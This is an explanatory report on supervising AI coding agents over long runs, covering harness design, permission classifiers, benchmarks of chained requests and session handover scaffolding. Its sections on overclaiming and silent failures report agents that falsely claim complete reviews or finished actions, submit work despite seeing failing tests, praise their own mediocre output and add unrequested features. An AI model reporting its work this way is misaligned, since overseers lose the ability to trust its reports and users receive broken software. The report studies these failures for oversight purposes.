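# Supervising AI coding agents that work for hours: scaffolding, checklists, review by second models and the limits of leaving them alone

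## What does it mean to supervise a coding agent that works for hours?

A coding agent is a language model that reads and edits a software project's files, runs commands and tests in a loop, and stops after reporting that the task is finished. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent all work this way. In 2026 Anthropic reported that the share of projects hosted on GitHub with coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025, and that Claude Code users averaged 20 hours a week with the tool.

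*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) found that the median turn, the stretch from a user's message until the agent stops, lasted about 45 seconds. Supervision gets difficult in the longest turns. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 in interactive sessions, where a user was nominally at the keyboard. In *Long-running Agents* (2026), the software engineer Osmani cites internal tests at Anthropic in which a model coded for more than 30 hours. Hardly anyone will watch 30 hours of file edits, so supervising such a run means arranging for a person or a program to catch the mistakes that matter without anyone following every step.

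### One run, step by step

The maintainer of a web application where a wholesaler's customers log in to see their past orders might type a single request to add an Export button to the orders page. The button should download the orders as a CSV file, the plain-text format that spreadsheet programs open.

The model can only produce text, so the software around it, called the harness, does everything else. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in OpenAI's Codex. The harness sends the model the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model replies with either a closing message or a request for a tool call, such as a command that lists a directory. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the existing text and sends all of it back to the model. This cycle repeats until the model replies without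 requesting a tool call.

*Coding agent fundamentals*, a set of UT Austin course slides, describes the operating system as a further layer that runs the commands the harness passes on, and nothing on disk changes until then. This matters for supervision because the harness can refuse a command, whatever text the model produced. Even a short prompt can start a lot of activity. In the slides' example, a two-sentence prompt leads to a text search, two test runs, a comparison of old and new code, a style check and a type check.

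Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying results. For the Export button, the agent first searches the repository (the project's files and their history) for the orders page, then opens the code that draws the table and the existing tests. Next it adds the button and a function that fetches orders from the database and writes them out as CSV. Then it writes and runs a test that exports three invented orders and checks that the file contains three rows. The test passes, and the agent reports the feature as complete.

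Up to this point, nothing outside the agent has confirmed its work. In Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, such a turn ends when the model judges the task complete, and the user receives "something it believes works". Suppose the new function lacks one condition and fetches every order in the database instead of only the logged-in customer's. The test data contained only one customer, so the test could not reveal the flaw. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) calls this a silent miss, meaning work that an agent submits as done although it fails tests the agent cannot see.

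The agent has made its changes on a branch, a separate line of development that leaves the main code unchanged. To get them into the product, it opens a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch into another. Reviewers see the changed lines, a discussion and the results of automatic checks. These checks are part of continuous integration (CI), which GitHub's *Continuous integration* describes as committing code to a shared repository often, and building and testing it each time. Many projects also protect their main branch. According to Microsoft's *What are pull requests?*, they commonly disable the merge button until one other collaborator has approved the changes and every required check has passed.

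For the Export button, CI runs the project's old tests and the agent's new one. They all pass because none of them covers who may export which orders. After that, only a reviewer who checks whose orders the database query returns can catch the missing restriction. If nobody checks, the maintainer merges the change, and after the next release any customer can download every other customer's orders.

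### What changes when the run lasts for hours

Bolin defines a model's context window as the maximum number of tokens (word fragments) it can handle in one call, input and output together. The harness resends the growing conversation with each call, so a turn with hundreds of tool calls can exhaust the window. Harnesses usually deal with this through compaction, which replaces the conversation with a shorter version once it passes a set length. Anthropic warns that its summaries keep the user's requests and key pieces of code but may lose detailed instructions from early in the conversation. A maintainer who wrote "customers must never see each other's data" in a long opening message can't count on that sentence still being there in hour four.

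An agent's work also gets worse before its context window is full, an effect Osmani (2026) calls context rot in *Agent Harness Engineering*. Osmani describes goals that lose detail each time a harness summarises them, until the agent does something nobody asked for.

The alternative to compaction is a new session, which starts with an empty context window. What the agent worked out earlier is lost unless it was saved in a file, such as the code, an instruction file or notes. Anthropic, quoted by Osmani, compares this to a project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* gives a hard limit of 59 minutes per session and advises users to break longer tasks into smaller ones. A day of agent work therefore often spans several sessions, and information can be lost between them.

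An early mistake also affects the work built on top of it. Say the maintainer queued three more requests behind the Export button: a weekly e-mail with the file attached, a version for accountants, and a data feed for partner firms. Each session finds the existing export function and reuses it. The missing condition now leaks orders through four channels, and the tests for the later features may well treat the faulty output as correct. Cuadron and Gupta gave ten agents chains of 20 consecutive requests on real projects and found that agents failed roughly twice as many requests when the existing code already contained an error as when it was sound. In a short run, a person looks at the result before making the next request, but in a long run the agent goes on to the next request without that check.

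### Where supervision can act

Research on supervising machines predates language models. Thomas Sheridan developed his framework of human supervisory control for systems such as autopilots and industrial robots. It has five stages: plan, teach, monitor, intervene and learn. In *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced developers work with coding agents and identified seven stages: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, manual fix and update assets. Teaching now comes after review, which fits an agent that works out its own approach and is corrected afterwards. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them at the researchers' own company, Microsoft, and found four forms of oversight: control set up in advance, joint planning, real-time monitoring and review afterwards.

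In *Harness engineering for coding agent users*, Böckeler (2026) sorts supervision measures into guides, which steer the agent before it acts, and sensors, which observe what it did and feed the result back. She argues that both are needed, because an agent with only sensors keeps repeating its mistakes, and with only guides nobody learns whether the rules worked.

The timing of a supervision measure is the most useful thing to know when judging whether it is enough, because timing determines what can be checked and how much harm has already happened. A run has five points at which a measure can be applied.

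| Point | What there is to inspect | Measures that act here | In the export example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the run | The request and the plan | Specification, instruction files and checklists, choice of permissions | A written rule that customers see only their own orders |
| During the run | Single commands and edits | Permission rules, sandboxes (closed environments for running commands), hooks (scripts the harness runs at fixed moments), human interruption | A block on connecting to the live customer database |
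| At submission | The finished change and the agent's report | Tests the agent did not write, review by a second model | A test with two customers instead of one |
| Before merging | The pull request | CI, human review, branch protection | A reviewer asks whose orders the query returns |
| After release | The running software | Monitoring, undoing the merge | An alert on unusually large downloads |

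Where a check belongs depends a good deal on how much it costs to run. Böckeler recommends running fast, deterministic checks, such as style checkers and quick tests, before a change is committed, and slower ones, such as a broad review by a model, after integration. She acknowledges that neither deterministic tools nor model reviewers reliably catch a misdiagnosed problem or a misunderstood instruction, and that no check can establish correctness if the human never specified what they wanted. The export flaw is close to this last case, because a reviewer at any later point can catch it only by knowing a rule about customers and their data that the maintainer may never have written down. The UT Austin slides advise supervisors to treat approving a plan as a separate decision from approving the result, and to name the evidence that will decide acceptance before the edits start, "before you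 have a diff to like".

### From approving each edit to handing over whole tasks

The earliest AI coding tools suggested a few lines in the editor, and the developer accepted, changed or rejected each suggestion. The first agents still asked permission before every edit and command. With GitHub's coding agent, a developer instead assigns a whole issue (a written bug report or feature request), and the agent works in the background and submits a draft pull request. At launch, GitHub still required a human to approve the agent's pull requests before CI would run on them, to protect the build and deployment systems. In March 2026 it let administrators turn off this requirement because waiting for approval delayed test results, according to GitHub's *Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows* (2026), but approval remained the default.

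Users also chose to give the agent more autonomy. In Anthropic's usage data, new users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions beforehand to stepping in when something goes wrong. That seems a fair reading of interactive work, but it applies poorly to an overnight run, because someone has to be at the screen to interrupt.

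In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode, a looser form of supervision, the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a classifier (a separate automatic check) that reviews the agent's actions and blocks risky ones, so the user no longer answers a prompt for each. One reason for the change was that users had been approving 97% of the prompts. The same users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, so they were still paying attention to plans. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. As time horizons grow, people increasingly work at the start and end of a run and leave the middle to software.

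### What would count as enough

A supervision measure is good enough for a given job if the errors it misses are few and mild enough to tolerate, and if people will keep spending the time and money it requires. Judging this takes several numbers. Suppose an agent submits 100 changes, of which 20 are wrong. A check catches 16 of the wrong changes and misses 4, and it also rejects 8 of the 80 sound ones. A third of its alarms (8 of 24) are false, and about 5% of the accepted changes (4 of 76) are still wrong. If a better agent gets only 2 changes in 100 wrong, and the check catches and falsely rejects changes at the same rates as before, roughly six of every seven alarms are false, which gives reviewers good reason to stop reading them.

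Anthropic compared its classifier with human testers. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions, each with one permission prompt that showed a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

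A second check helps only to the extent that it catches what the first one misses. The classifier allowed 116 dangerous commands, and the humans stopped 6 of them. Having all of those people review what the classifier allowed would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943, and 110 dangerous commands would have passed both checks.

These figures call for caution because Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers had less to lose because they were not working in their own code. The experiment also gives no false alarm rate. The nearest figure comes from Gusto, a customer, where about 10% of sessions included a block, with no count of how many blocks were justified. The classifier looks only for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. It may be nearly sufficient for dangerous commands, but it does not catch wrong code, such as a faulty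 export function written into a project file.

How many missed mistakes a supervisor can tolerate depends on whether the damage can be undone. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a user can reverse a bad edit, but Anthropic notes that this doesn't cover remote systems such as databases and deployments. Anthropic's own automated estimate is that only about 0.8% of tool calls on its public API are irreversible, though at that average rate a run of a thousand calls would include about eight.

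The Export button could fail in either way. If the agent gets a column heading wrong, the maintainer corrects it the next morning, so a check that misses one such error in ten is adequate. If the function exports other customers' orders, the maintainer can undo the merge within minutes of finding out, but the files customers have already downloaded stay on their computers.

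## What goes wrong when nobody checks the work?

In the export example, the flaw reaches customers because nobody checks the agent's claim to be finished before building on its work. Cuadron and Gupta, researchers at Amazon, built the benchmark BOBA-Bench to measure how often that happens and how much it harms later requests. It contains 280 chains of 20 requests each, from 140 open-source Python projects. Ten models worked through them without being told whether their code was correct.

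### How BOBA-Bench works

The requests come from real development. Cuadron and Gupta searched each project's history for runs of consecutive commits (saved sets of changes) that altered both the program and its tests. A run became a request if the developers' new tests failed on the code before it and passed on the code after it. A language model then wrote a specification from the new tests, the commit messages and any linked bug reports, without seeing the developers' solution. Models from three families had to agree that the specification gave a competent engineer enough information to pass the tests. Finally, the researchers replayed the developers' own changes and kept a chain only if those changes passed every test at every step.

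The agent receives the 20 specifications one at a time, each in a fresh session that starts with the repository as the previous session left it. It can write and run its own tests before it submits. A separate grader then runs the hidden tests for that specification and all earlier ones. The agent never learns the result, and it receives the next specification whether or not its submission passed.

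The grader records silent misses, where a submission fails the new request's tests, and regressions, where it breaks a test that passed before. The main score counts a chain as complete if the code passes every hidden test after request 20, even if the agent broke something earlier and then repaired it. A stricter score also requires every request to have passed at its own step, with no regressions. Each model attempted every chain eight times.

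### Most requests succeed, and half the chains fail

The agents completed an average of 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of chains of requests. On the stricter score, the average was 39%. The Claude models below are from Anthropic, the GPT models from OpenAI, the GLM models from Zhipu AI and Kimi from Moonshot AI.

| Model | Chains complete (%) | Chains clean throughout (%) | Requests completed inside chains (%) |
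|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 66.7 | 55.8 | 84.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61.6 | 50.5 | 80.8 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.2 | 38.7 | 75.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 51.5 | 38.2 | 73.2 |
| GLM-5.3 | 51.2 | 39.8 | 73.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 51.1 | 40.9 | 73.9 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50.3 | 37.6 | 74.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 45.2 | 33.3 | 71.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2 | 33.7 | 68.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.2 | 27.5 | 66.2 |

The seven models from GPT-6 Astra down to Kimi K3 are mostly too close together to rank.

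The last column is compatible with the 95% because the two measure different things. Inside a chain, a request counts as completed only if the submission also passes any tests that earlier requests left failing. One missed requirement at request 6 therefore counts against every later request until the agent fixes it. In the ten models' first attempts, 73% of requests ended with every test passing. Another 18% added no new failure but still had an old one, and about 9% added a new one. So agents introduced new failures fairly rarely, but then worked for a long time without fixing them.

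### The arithmetic of twenty requests

An agent whose work so far is all correct has some chance *h* of making its first mistake on the next request. If *h* stays constant, the chance of completing 20 requests without a mistake is (1 − *h*)²⁰. In BOBA-Bench, *h* ranges from about 3% for the best model to about 6% for the worst. That gives 0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54 and 0.94²⁰ ≈ 0.29, close to the strict scores of 55.8% and 27.5%. With each model's exact rate, the formula's result is only 0.6 to 2.9 percentage points above the strict score for that model's first attempts.

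This makes the fall from 95% to 51% less striking. An agent that gets 95% of requests right, and whose mistakes don't affect later work, would complete only 36% of chains without a mistake (0.95²⁰). The main score is higher because agents sometimes repair a mistake before the end. The fall alone therefore can't show that early mistakes damage later work, and Cuadron and Gupta ran separate experiments to test whether they do.

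By the same formula, *h* would have to fall to about 0.5%, roughly a fifth of Opus 5.5's rate, for 90% of 20-request chains to stay clean. If *h* held steady at 3%, only about one chain in twenty would stay clean for 100 requests.

Real chains are less uniform than the formula assumes. On the first attempt, all ten models failed on 44 of the 280 chains, and none failed on another 46. If failures were independent, there would have been fewer than one chain of each kind. When two models both failed in a chain, their first failure came at the same request 45% of the time, against 5% by chance. A supervisor who could spot the hard requests beforehand would know where to focus.

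### Agent-written code is a sound base until it contains a mistake

Agents might do badly on chains of requests because they write code that is awkward to extend, even when it works. To test this, Cuadron and Gupta gave each agent the same next request on two versions of a project, one where the developers had written all the earlier code and one where the agent had written it, retrying each earlier request until its work passed the hidden tests.

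Agents were almost as successful building on their own code as on the developers' code. Across eleven models, success rates ranged from 92% to 97% on the developers' code and from 90% to 96% on the agent's own. The average drop was one percentage point and the largest was 3.6. The comparison includes only points at which all of the agent's earlier work had passed, and draws on 118 to 131 of the 140 projects, depending on the model. It shows that agent code is good to build on when the agent can eventually get it right.

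The researchers then left an agent's undetected mistake in place and issued the next request. They counted only failures of the new request's tests, to avoid counting the old mistake twice. For three of the five models in this experiment, they also tried the same requests on the developers' code.

| Share of next requests that failed (%) | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-6 Astra | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
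| After a request that passed its hidden tests | 3.8 | 4.3 | 9.6 |
| After an unnoticed mistake | 21.8 | 28.5 | 25.0 |
| Same requests as in the row above, on the developers' code | 13.1 | 13.5 | 5.6 |

An unnoticed mistake makes the next request more likely to fail, but by less than the first two rows suggest, because requests that follow a mistake tend to be harder. The last two rows compare the same requests and still differ by 9 to 19 points. The difference of about 9 points for Fable 5 could be chance, but the differences for the other two models are too large for that.

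Requests fail more often when the work they build on contains more mistakes. In the main runs, Claude Opus 5 passed 96% of requests when nothing they built on was broken and 61% when three or more earlier requests were still failing. Some of that gap is again due to hard projects, which accumulate more mistakes.

Mistakes also tend to persist. Of 12,401 tests that failed at some point in a chain, only 27% passed again, usually within one or two requests. Changing the harness did not help, and models that reviewed finished code did barely better than chance. Agents recovered part of the loss when an outside message told them only that verification had failed.

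### How the mistakes get in

Cuadron and Gupta had a model sort 4,787 failed requests by cause, and describe four patterns.

Chains most often went wrong because the agent broke something that already worked, usually its own earlier work. This accounted for 44% of first failures and 28% of all failures. In one case, GPT-5.6 was extending cleo, a Python library for building command-line programs. Request 8 asked for decorators, which are labels written above a function to give it extra behaviour, and one decorator alone had to register the function as a command. GPT-5.6 built this and passed. Request 9 asked for several decorators to work together on one function.

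In its new session, the agent considered whether to preserve how a lone decorator behaved. It checked the project's history, found that the latest commit had just added the decorators, and wrote, "There was no earlier decorator contract to preserve". That commit was its own work from request 8. The agent rewrote the decorators, saw all 41 of the application's visible tests pass, and submitted. The new test for request 9 also passed, but two hidden tests from request 8 failed and kept failing for the rest of the chain.

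A supervisor who tested only the new feature would have accepted this change. They would also have accepted the changes behind 38.5% of all first failures, where the tests for the request passed and only older behaviour broke.

In another 14% of failures, the agent left out part of the specification. In 18%, it attempted everything, but either the code computed the wrong result (11%) or the new code was correct and nothing in the program called it (7%).

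The fourth pattern is that agents tested the code they had written instead of what the request asked for, as in an export test with only one customer. This explains why they submitted so many of these mistakes as finished work. They ran tests before 97% of submissions, but a passing run was almost no evidence that the work was correct. Submissions that followed a passing run failed their hidden tests 8.3% of the time, compared with 8.6% for all submissions.

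These labels are rough. When two judge models sorted the same failures in an earlier round, they chose the same label only 55% of the time. A second judge also re-ran the most doubtful cases and attributed 795 of them, about a sixth of all failures, to hidden tests that were stricter than the specification or contradicted it. The agents' true error rate is probably somewhat lower than the scores imply.

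### How far the result carries

BOBA-Bench covers only Python, and many of its projects are small. The median project had 424 lines of code when its first chain began. No human has yet reviewed the specifications. In a typical chain of twenty requests, the longest sequence in which each request depended on the one before was about six, judging by the names and modules that later requests reuse. Three of the Claude models, including the top scorer, could reproduce 14% to 19% of sampled code changes almost word for word, though they did no measurably better on the projects they had memorised.

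The benchmark is harsher than ordinary work in one respect. Its hidden tests never enter the repository, so an agent at request 9 has no tests for what request 8 required. A real team would normally merge the tests along with the feature. When the researchers made the tests from earlier requests visible in the authorship experiment, success on the next request rose by 4 to 5 points for the two models with clean data.

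Ordinary work is also harsher because its requests are often vaguer than a specification that three models have checked against the tests. Cuadron and Gupta measured whether code passes fixed tests, and make no claim about whether it does what a user wanted.

### Reports of work that never happened

An agent that submits a wrong change has often misjudged its own code, but sometimes it has already seen evidence of the error. In a sample of 300 silent misses by five models, at least 43 agents saw a test fail and submitted anyway, and the same test later failed in grading.

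*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) examines cases where an agent's report conflicts with its own log. The researchers asked twelve models to review sets of files, in tasks such as auditing the security of a billing service or deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. The files always fitted into the model's context window, and the prompt asked the agent to say how it had scoped its review. The researchers then compared the report with the log of what the agent had opened. They used a lenient standard, under which a single distinctive line from a file counted as having looked at it.

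Agents left at least one file entirely unread in 67.9% of 1,140 review runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed the review was complete, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. Only about one in five disclosed it. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading in either way ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and more capable models were no more likely to disclose the gap than others in the same family.

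Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the files, compared with 32% for agents that had looked at every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed even more (77%), but their readers knew to look again.

The models read more files when they split the work among subagents, helper sessions that each take part of a job, but their reports were no more honest. When the researchers required six of the models to delegate, each one failed to disclose the gaps in 83% to 100% of its reviews that were still incomplete.

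Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that look successful, but they did not test this. They note that OpenAI had earlier tried to correct false claims in its o3 model by rewarding honest admissions of failure. The GPT-5.6 models came out after that, and 93.6% of their incomplete reviews were misleading.

These percentages may not hold for coding agents in general. The study used only five scenarios, which the researchers made demanding because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The tasks also involved reading files rather than writing code. They do resemble the repository audit a maintainer might request before a release, where falsely claiming to have checked everything is one of the worst answers an agent could give.

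Customer-service agents show the same habit. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) compared what agents from eight model families told customers with what the database recorded in 9,876 simulated conversations. The agent claimed to have completed the action in 45% of failed airline conversations and 47% of failed retail ones.

In telecom cases the figure was only 3%. The simulated customer could check the result independently in those cases, which may have kept the agents accurate. Advani treats this explanation as tentative because the telecom tasks differ from the rest in other ways too. In a second set of tasks, where agents wrote code to operate everyday apps, they claimed success in 75.8% of the failed runs that ended with a status report. Those models date from the GPT-4o era, so the number is mostly of historical interest.

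A supervisor can more easily catch a report that contradicts the log, because a program can compare the claimed actions with the recorded ones. That comparison would not have caught the cleo mistake, since the agent had run the tests it mentioned and they had passed.

### Code that works but gets harder to change

Hidden tests show only whether code behaves correctly. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) examines how the code is structured, using 36 programming problems with 196 checkpoints in total. The agent starts each problem with an empty directory and extends its own code to meet a new specification at each checkpoint. The specifications describe only the program's outward behaviour, so the agent makes every design decision. One problem begins with a search tool for Python files, adds support for two more programming languages at the second checkpoint, and adds another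 three by the end. An agent that writes every function specifically for Python at the start has to rewrite a lot of code later.

The first measure, structural erosion, tracks how much of a program's complexity is concentrated in a few large, complex functions. It uses cyclomatic complexity, the number of independent paths through a function, which rises with each branch. Each function is weighted by its cyclomatic complexity times the square root of its length in lines. Erosion is the share of the total weight in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10.

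Suppose a program has ten small functions, each with complexity 3 and 16 lines, and one large function with complexity 12 and 100 lines. The small ones weigh 3 × 4 = 12 each, or 120 together, and the large one weighs 12 × 10 = 120, so erosion is 50%. If an agent adds a feature to the large function, increasing its complexity to 24 and its length to 144 lines, that function weighs 24 × 12 = 288 and erosion rises to 71%.

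The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code.

Across 15 models, erosion rose in 77% of runs and verbosity in 75.5%. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, the program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints because the agent kept adding near-identical branches for each option. The average cost of a checkpoint more than doubled from the start of a problem to the end.

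Orlanski and colleagues compared the agents' code with 473 open-source Python repositories. Erosion averaged 0.68 in the agents' code and 0.34 in the repositories, and verbosity averaged 0.44 and 0.19. Mature, popular projects are a poor comparison for programs an agent has just written from scratch, but the hobby projects in the sample scored about the same as the famous ones. Erosion also rose in 53% of the repositories, so people also let code decay, but less often and more slowly.

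Telling the agent to write better code helped at the start. With a prompt that listed bad habits to avoid, average erosion was 34% to 58% lower in three GPT models. In two of the three, quality still declined from checkpoint to checkpoint, and the share of checkpoints passed fell by 2.4 points on average.

That share was low to begin with. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed every test at only 14.8% of checkpoints, and no agent got through a whole problem. The hidden tests include edge cases that the specification only implies, and an unrepaired mistake counts against every later checkpoint, so the figure is a poor guide to how agents handle ordinary requests. The newest models in the comparison were GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and later ones may do better.

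It is not obvious how this fits with the BOBA-Bench result that verified agent code is nearly as good a base for further changes as human code. The two studies probably measure different things. Cuadron and Gupta tested whether an agent's next change passes its tests, and in the five models they first examined, agent-written code showed no clear disadvantage even after 14 earlier requests. An agent can apparently keep passing tests for a while despite a 240-line function. Orlanski and colleagues did see pass rates drop as their problems went on, but they did not separate the effect of bad structure from the effects of harder requests and leftover mistakes.

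Neither study ran long enough to show whether the decline eventually stops an agent from making correct changes. It causes problems sooner for anyone who has to read the code. A reviewer will notice a missing customer restriction more easily in a ten-line export function than among hundreds of lines of repeated branches.

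## How does scaffolding carry work across many sessions?

When GPT-5.6 rewrote the decorators in cleo, it could read the code and the commit history but had no record of what the previous request had required. Every new session lacks such a record unless the harness saves more than the code. Harnesses built for long runs therefore keep files that list what the software must do, what already works and what comes next, and they make the model read those files in each session before it changes anything.

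### A feature list and one feature per session

The best-known design comes from Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025). It responds to three failures. Agents tried to build a whole application at once and ran out of context halfway, leaving broken code and no notes. Agents in later sessions saw how much was already built and declared the project finished too early. Agents also marked features as complete without testing them end to end.

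Anthropic's harness splits the work between an initializer agent, which runs once, and the coding sessions that follow. Say the request is for a clone of the office chat tool Slack. According to *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a site of engineering notes that summarises the design, the initializer writes a script that starts the development environment, a progress file, and a feature list with more than 200 entries. Then it makes a first commit. Each later session works through the same steps:

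1. Read the progress file and the commit history to find out where the work stands.
2. Pick one feature from the list.
3. Build that feature completely.
4. Try it in a real browser, which the agent operates through an automation tool called Puppeteer.
5. Commit the code, mark the feature as passing, and leave the files in order for the next session.

Every feature on the list starts marked as failing. Maxim AI's *The Discipline Layer* presents this as a guard against agents declaring the work finished too early, since an agent that opens the list can see exactly how much is missing. In coding sessions, agents may edit only the field that records whether a feature passes. The list is in JSON, a strict data format, because agents are less likely to make stray edits to JSON than to ordinary text.

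For the web shop's orders page, one entry might read "a customer can download their orders as a CSV file" and another "the file contains no other customer's orders". If both are on the list, some session has to test the second. If the initializer writes only the first, a later session can try the button with a single test customer, see a correct file and mark the feature as passing. Later sessions then treat the feature as finished, even if the file would include other customers' orders. Another weakness of the design is that the agent that built a feature also decides whether it passes.

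### Compaction compared with a context reset

The November harness relies on context resets because compaction alone wasn't enough for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in Anthropic's tests. The model tended to wrap up its work early as it approached what it took to be its context limit, a habit Anthropic calls context anxiety. The habit could persist after compaction because the same session continued with a shortened history. Starting an empty session eliminated the habit, but the handover has to contain everything the next session needs, and each restart takes extra time and tokens.

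Compaction may drop an instruction typed hours earlier, but a rule saved in a file appears word for word in every session that reads the file. A file is therefore the safer place, under either method, for a requirement such as keeping each customer's data separate.

Claude Opus 4.5 largely stopped ending work too early, so Anthropic removed the resets from its next harness and ran each build as one continuous session with compaction. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* uses this as an example of how a harness encodes assumptions about what a model can't do, and how those assumptions become outdated.

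### Restarting the agent in a loop

A much cruder harness fits on one line:

`while :; do cat PROMPT.md | claude-code ; done`

*Ralph Wiggum as a "software engineer"* (Huntley, 2025) describes a command that runs a coding agent in an endless loop, with the same written prompt each time. Huntley named the technique after a character in *The Simpsons* and used it to build a new programming language. Each run begins with an empty context window, and the agent reads the same specifications and a prioritised to-do list. It picks the most important item, implements it, runs the tests for that code, updates the list and commits.

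Huntley insists on one item per pass, because results get worse as the context window fills. He also has the agent write down why each test exists, because a later session won't know the reason and may delete a test that still matters. A note like this from request 8 might have saved the decorators in cleo.

The loop needs more attention than its one line of code suggests. Huntley watches the output for bad habits and changes the prompt when one appears. For example, the agent often searches the code, misses an existing function and writes a second version. He often throws away the to-do list and has the agent make a new one. Some mornings he finds code that doesn't compile and has to choose between resetting it and writing prompts to fix it. It took him a month to notice that his specification defined one keyword in two conflicting ways, which had wasted a lot of the agent's time. HumanLayer's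 *A Brief History of Ralph* describes what Huntley calls overbaking, when the loop runs too long and the agent starts adding things nobody wanted, such as support for post-quantum cryptography.

Anthropic offers its own version as a plugin, *Ralph Loop*, which has almost 200,000 installs. It uses a hook to block the session from exiting and then feeds it the same prompt again. The plugin's description recommends it for well-defined projects with clear success criteria.

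That advice matters because a restart gives the agent no new information about whether its work is right. When Cuadron and Gupta restarted agents on the same code after a silent miss, without telling them that anything was wrong, restarting did not help. A loop can get an agent through a long list of unfinished work, and the agent can fix whatever its tests reveal, but it has no particular reason to go back to the export function if the only test passes.

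### A planner, a generator and an evaluator

In March 2026 Anthropic described a harness with three roles, in which the agent that writes the code does not judge it. When Anthropic's engineers asked agents to judge their own work, the agents tended to praise it even when it was plainly mediocre.

The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a full product specification. It avoids technical detail, since a wrong detail would cause errors in everything that follows. The generator then builds one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. The evaluator tests the running application through Playwright, another browser-automation tool, by clicking through the pages as a user would. It also checks the database and the interfaces between the program's parts.

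The generator and evaluator communicate through files. Before each sprint, the generator proposes what it will build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two revise it until they agree on a contract that defines what counts as done. One contract, for the level editor of a game-making program, had 27 criteria. After the sprint, the evaluator grades product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any grade falls below its minimum, the sprint fails and the generator gets a list of what went wrong.

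Anthropic asked the full harness and a single agent, with the same one-sentence request, to build a program that lets users design and play simple 2D video games. Both used Claude Opus 4.5. The single agent's program looked reasonable at first, but the games didn't work. Characters appeared on the screen but didn't respond to the controls, because the code that defined them was not properly connected to the code that ran the game.

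The harness run lasted six hours and cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent, according to First AI Movers' *Harness Design Is Becoming the Real Moat in AI Agents*. Its planner expanded the request into 16 features over ten sprints. The engineer who tried the result could move a character and play, though the character sank into platforms and one level had a wall too high to jump. Some of the extra cost went into building a much larger program. The comparison also used only one run of each kind, and the person who designed the harness judged the results, so it shows that the harness can save a build that would otherwise fail, but not how often.

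The evaluator was poor at first. It would find a real problem, then dismiss it as minor and approve the work. It also tested superficially and missed edge cases. The engineer read its logs for judgments he disagreed with and rewrote its instructions. It took several rounds of this before the grading seemed reasonable, and even then the evaluator missed bugs in features it hadn't explored thoroughly. Tuning an evaluator is therefore still a form of supervision, but it happens earlier and less often.

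Anthropic then tried to simplify the harness. A radical cut made the results worse and left it unclear which parts had mattered, so the engineer began removing one part at a time. The release of Claude Opus 4.6 during this work was another reason to simplify. The new model could work coherently for over two hours without sprints, so the engineer removed them and moved the evaluator to the end of the build. The engineer kept the planner because without it the generator started coding immediately and produced a program with fewer features.

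A run with the slimmer harness built a browser-based music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator still found serious gaps. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound. Anthropic concluded that an evaluator is worth its cost when a task is beyond what the current model does reliably alone. That's sensible, but the supervisor has to know which tasks those are, and an agent's own report is a poor way to find out.

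### Cursor's planners and workers

Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, ran hundreds of agents on one project. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin, January 2026) describes how the company's early attempts failed. All agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, with a lock to stop two of them from taking the same one. Agents held the lock too long or forgot to release it, and twenty agents slowed to the output of two or three. Even after Cursor removed the locks, no agent took responsibility for anything difficult, and they all made small, safe changes.

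Cursor then separated planning from coding. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* describes the February design, in which a root planner owns the whole assignment and writes no code. It can hand parts of the assignment to subplanners, which can divide their parts again. Each worker takes one task, completes it in its own copy of the repository, and writes a handover listing what it did, what it changed from the plan and any concerns. The planner that requested the task uses the handover to plan the next steps.

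An earlier version gave one agent the jobs of planning, delegating, reviewing and merging. The agent stopped at random, did the work itself instead of delegating it, and claimed to be finished before it was. Lin attributed this to the agent having too many roles at once. Cursor also removed an integrator that inspected and merged everyone's work, because it had become a bottleneck for hundreds of workers, and a judge that decided whether to continue, because it seemed unnecessary.

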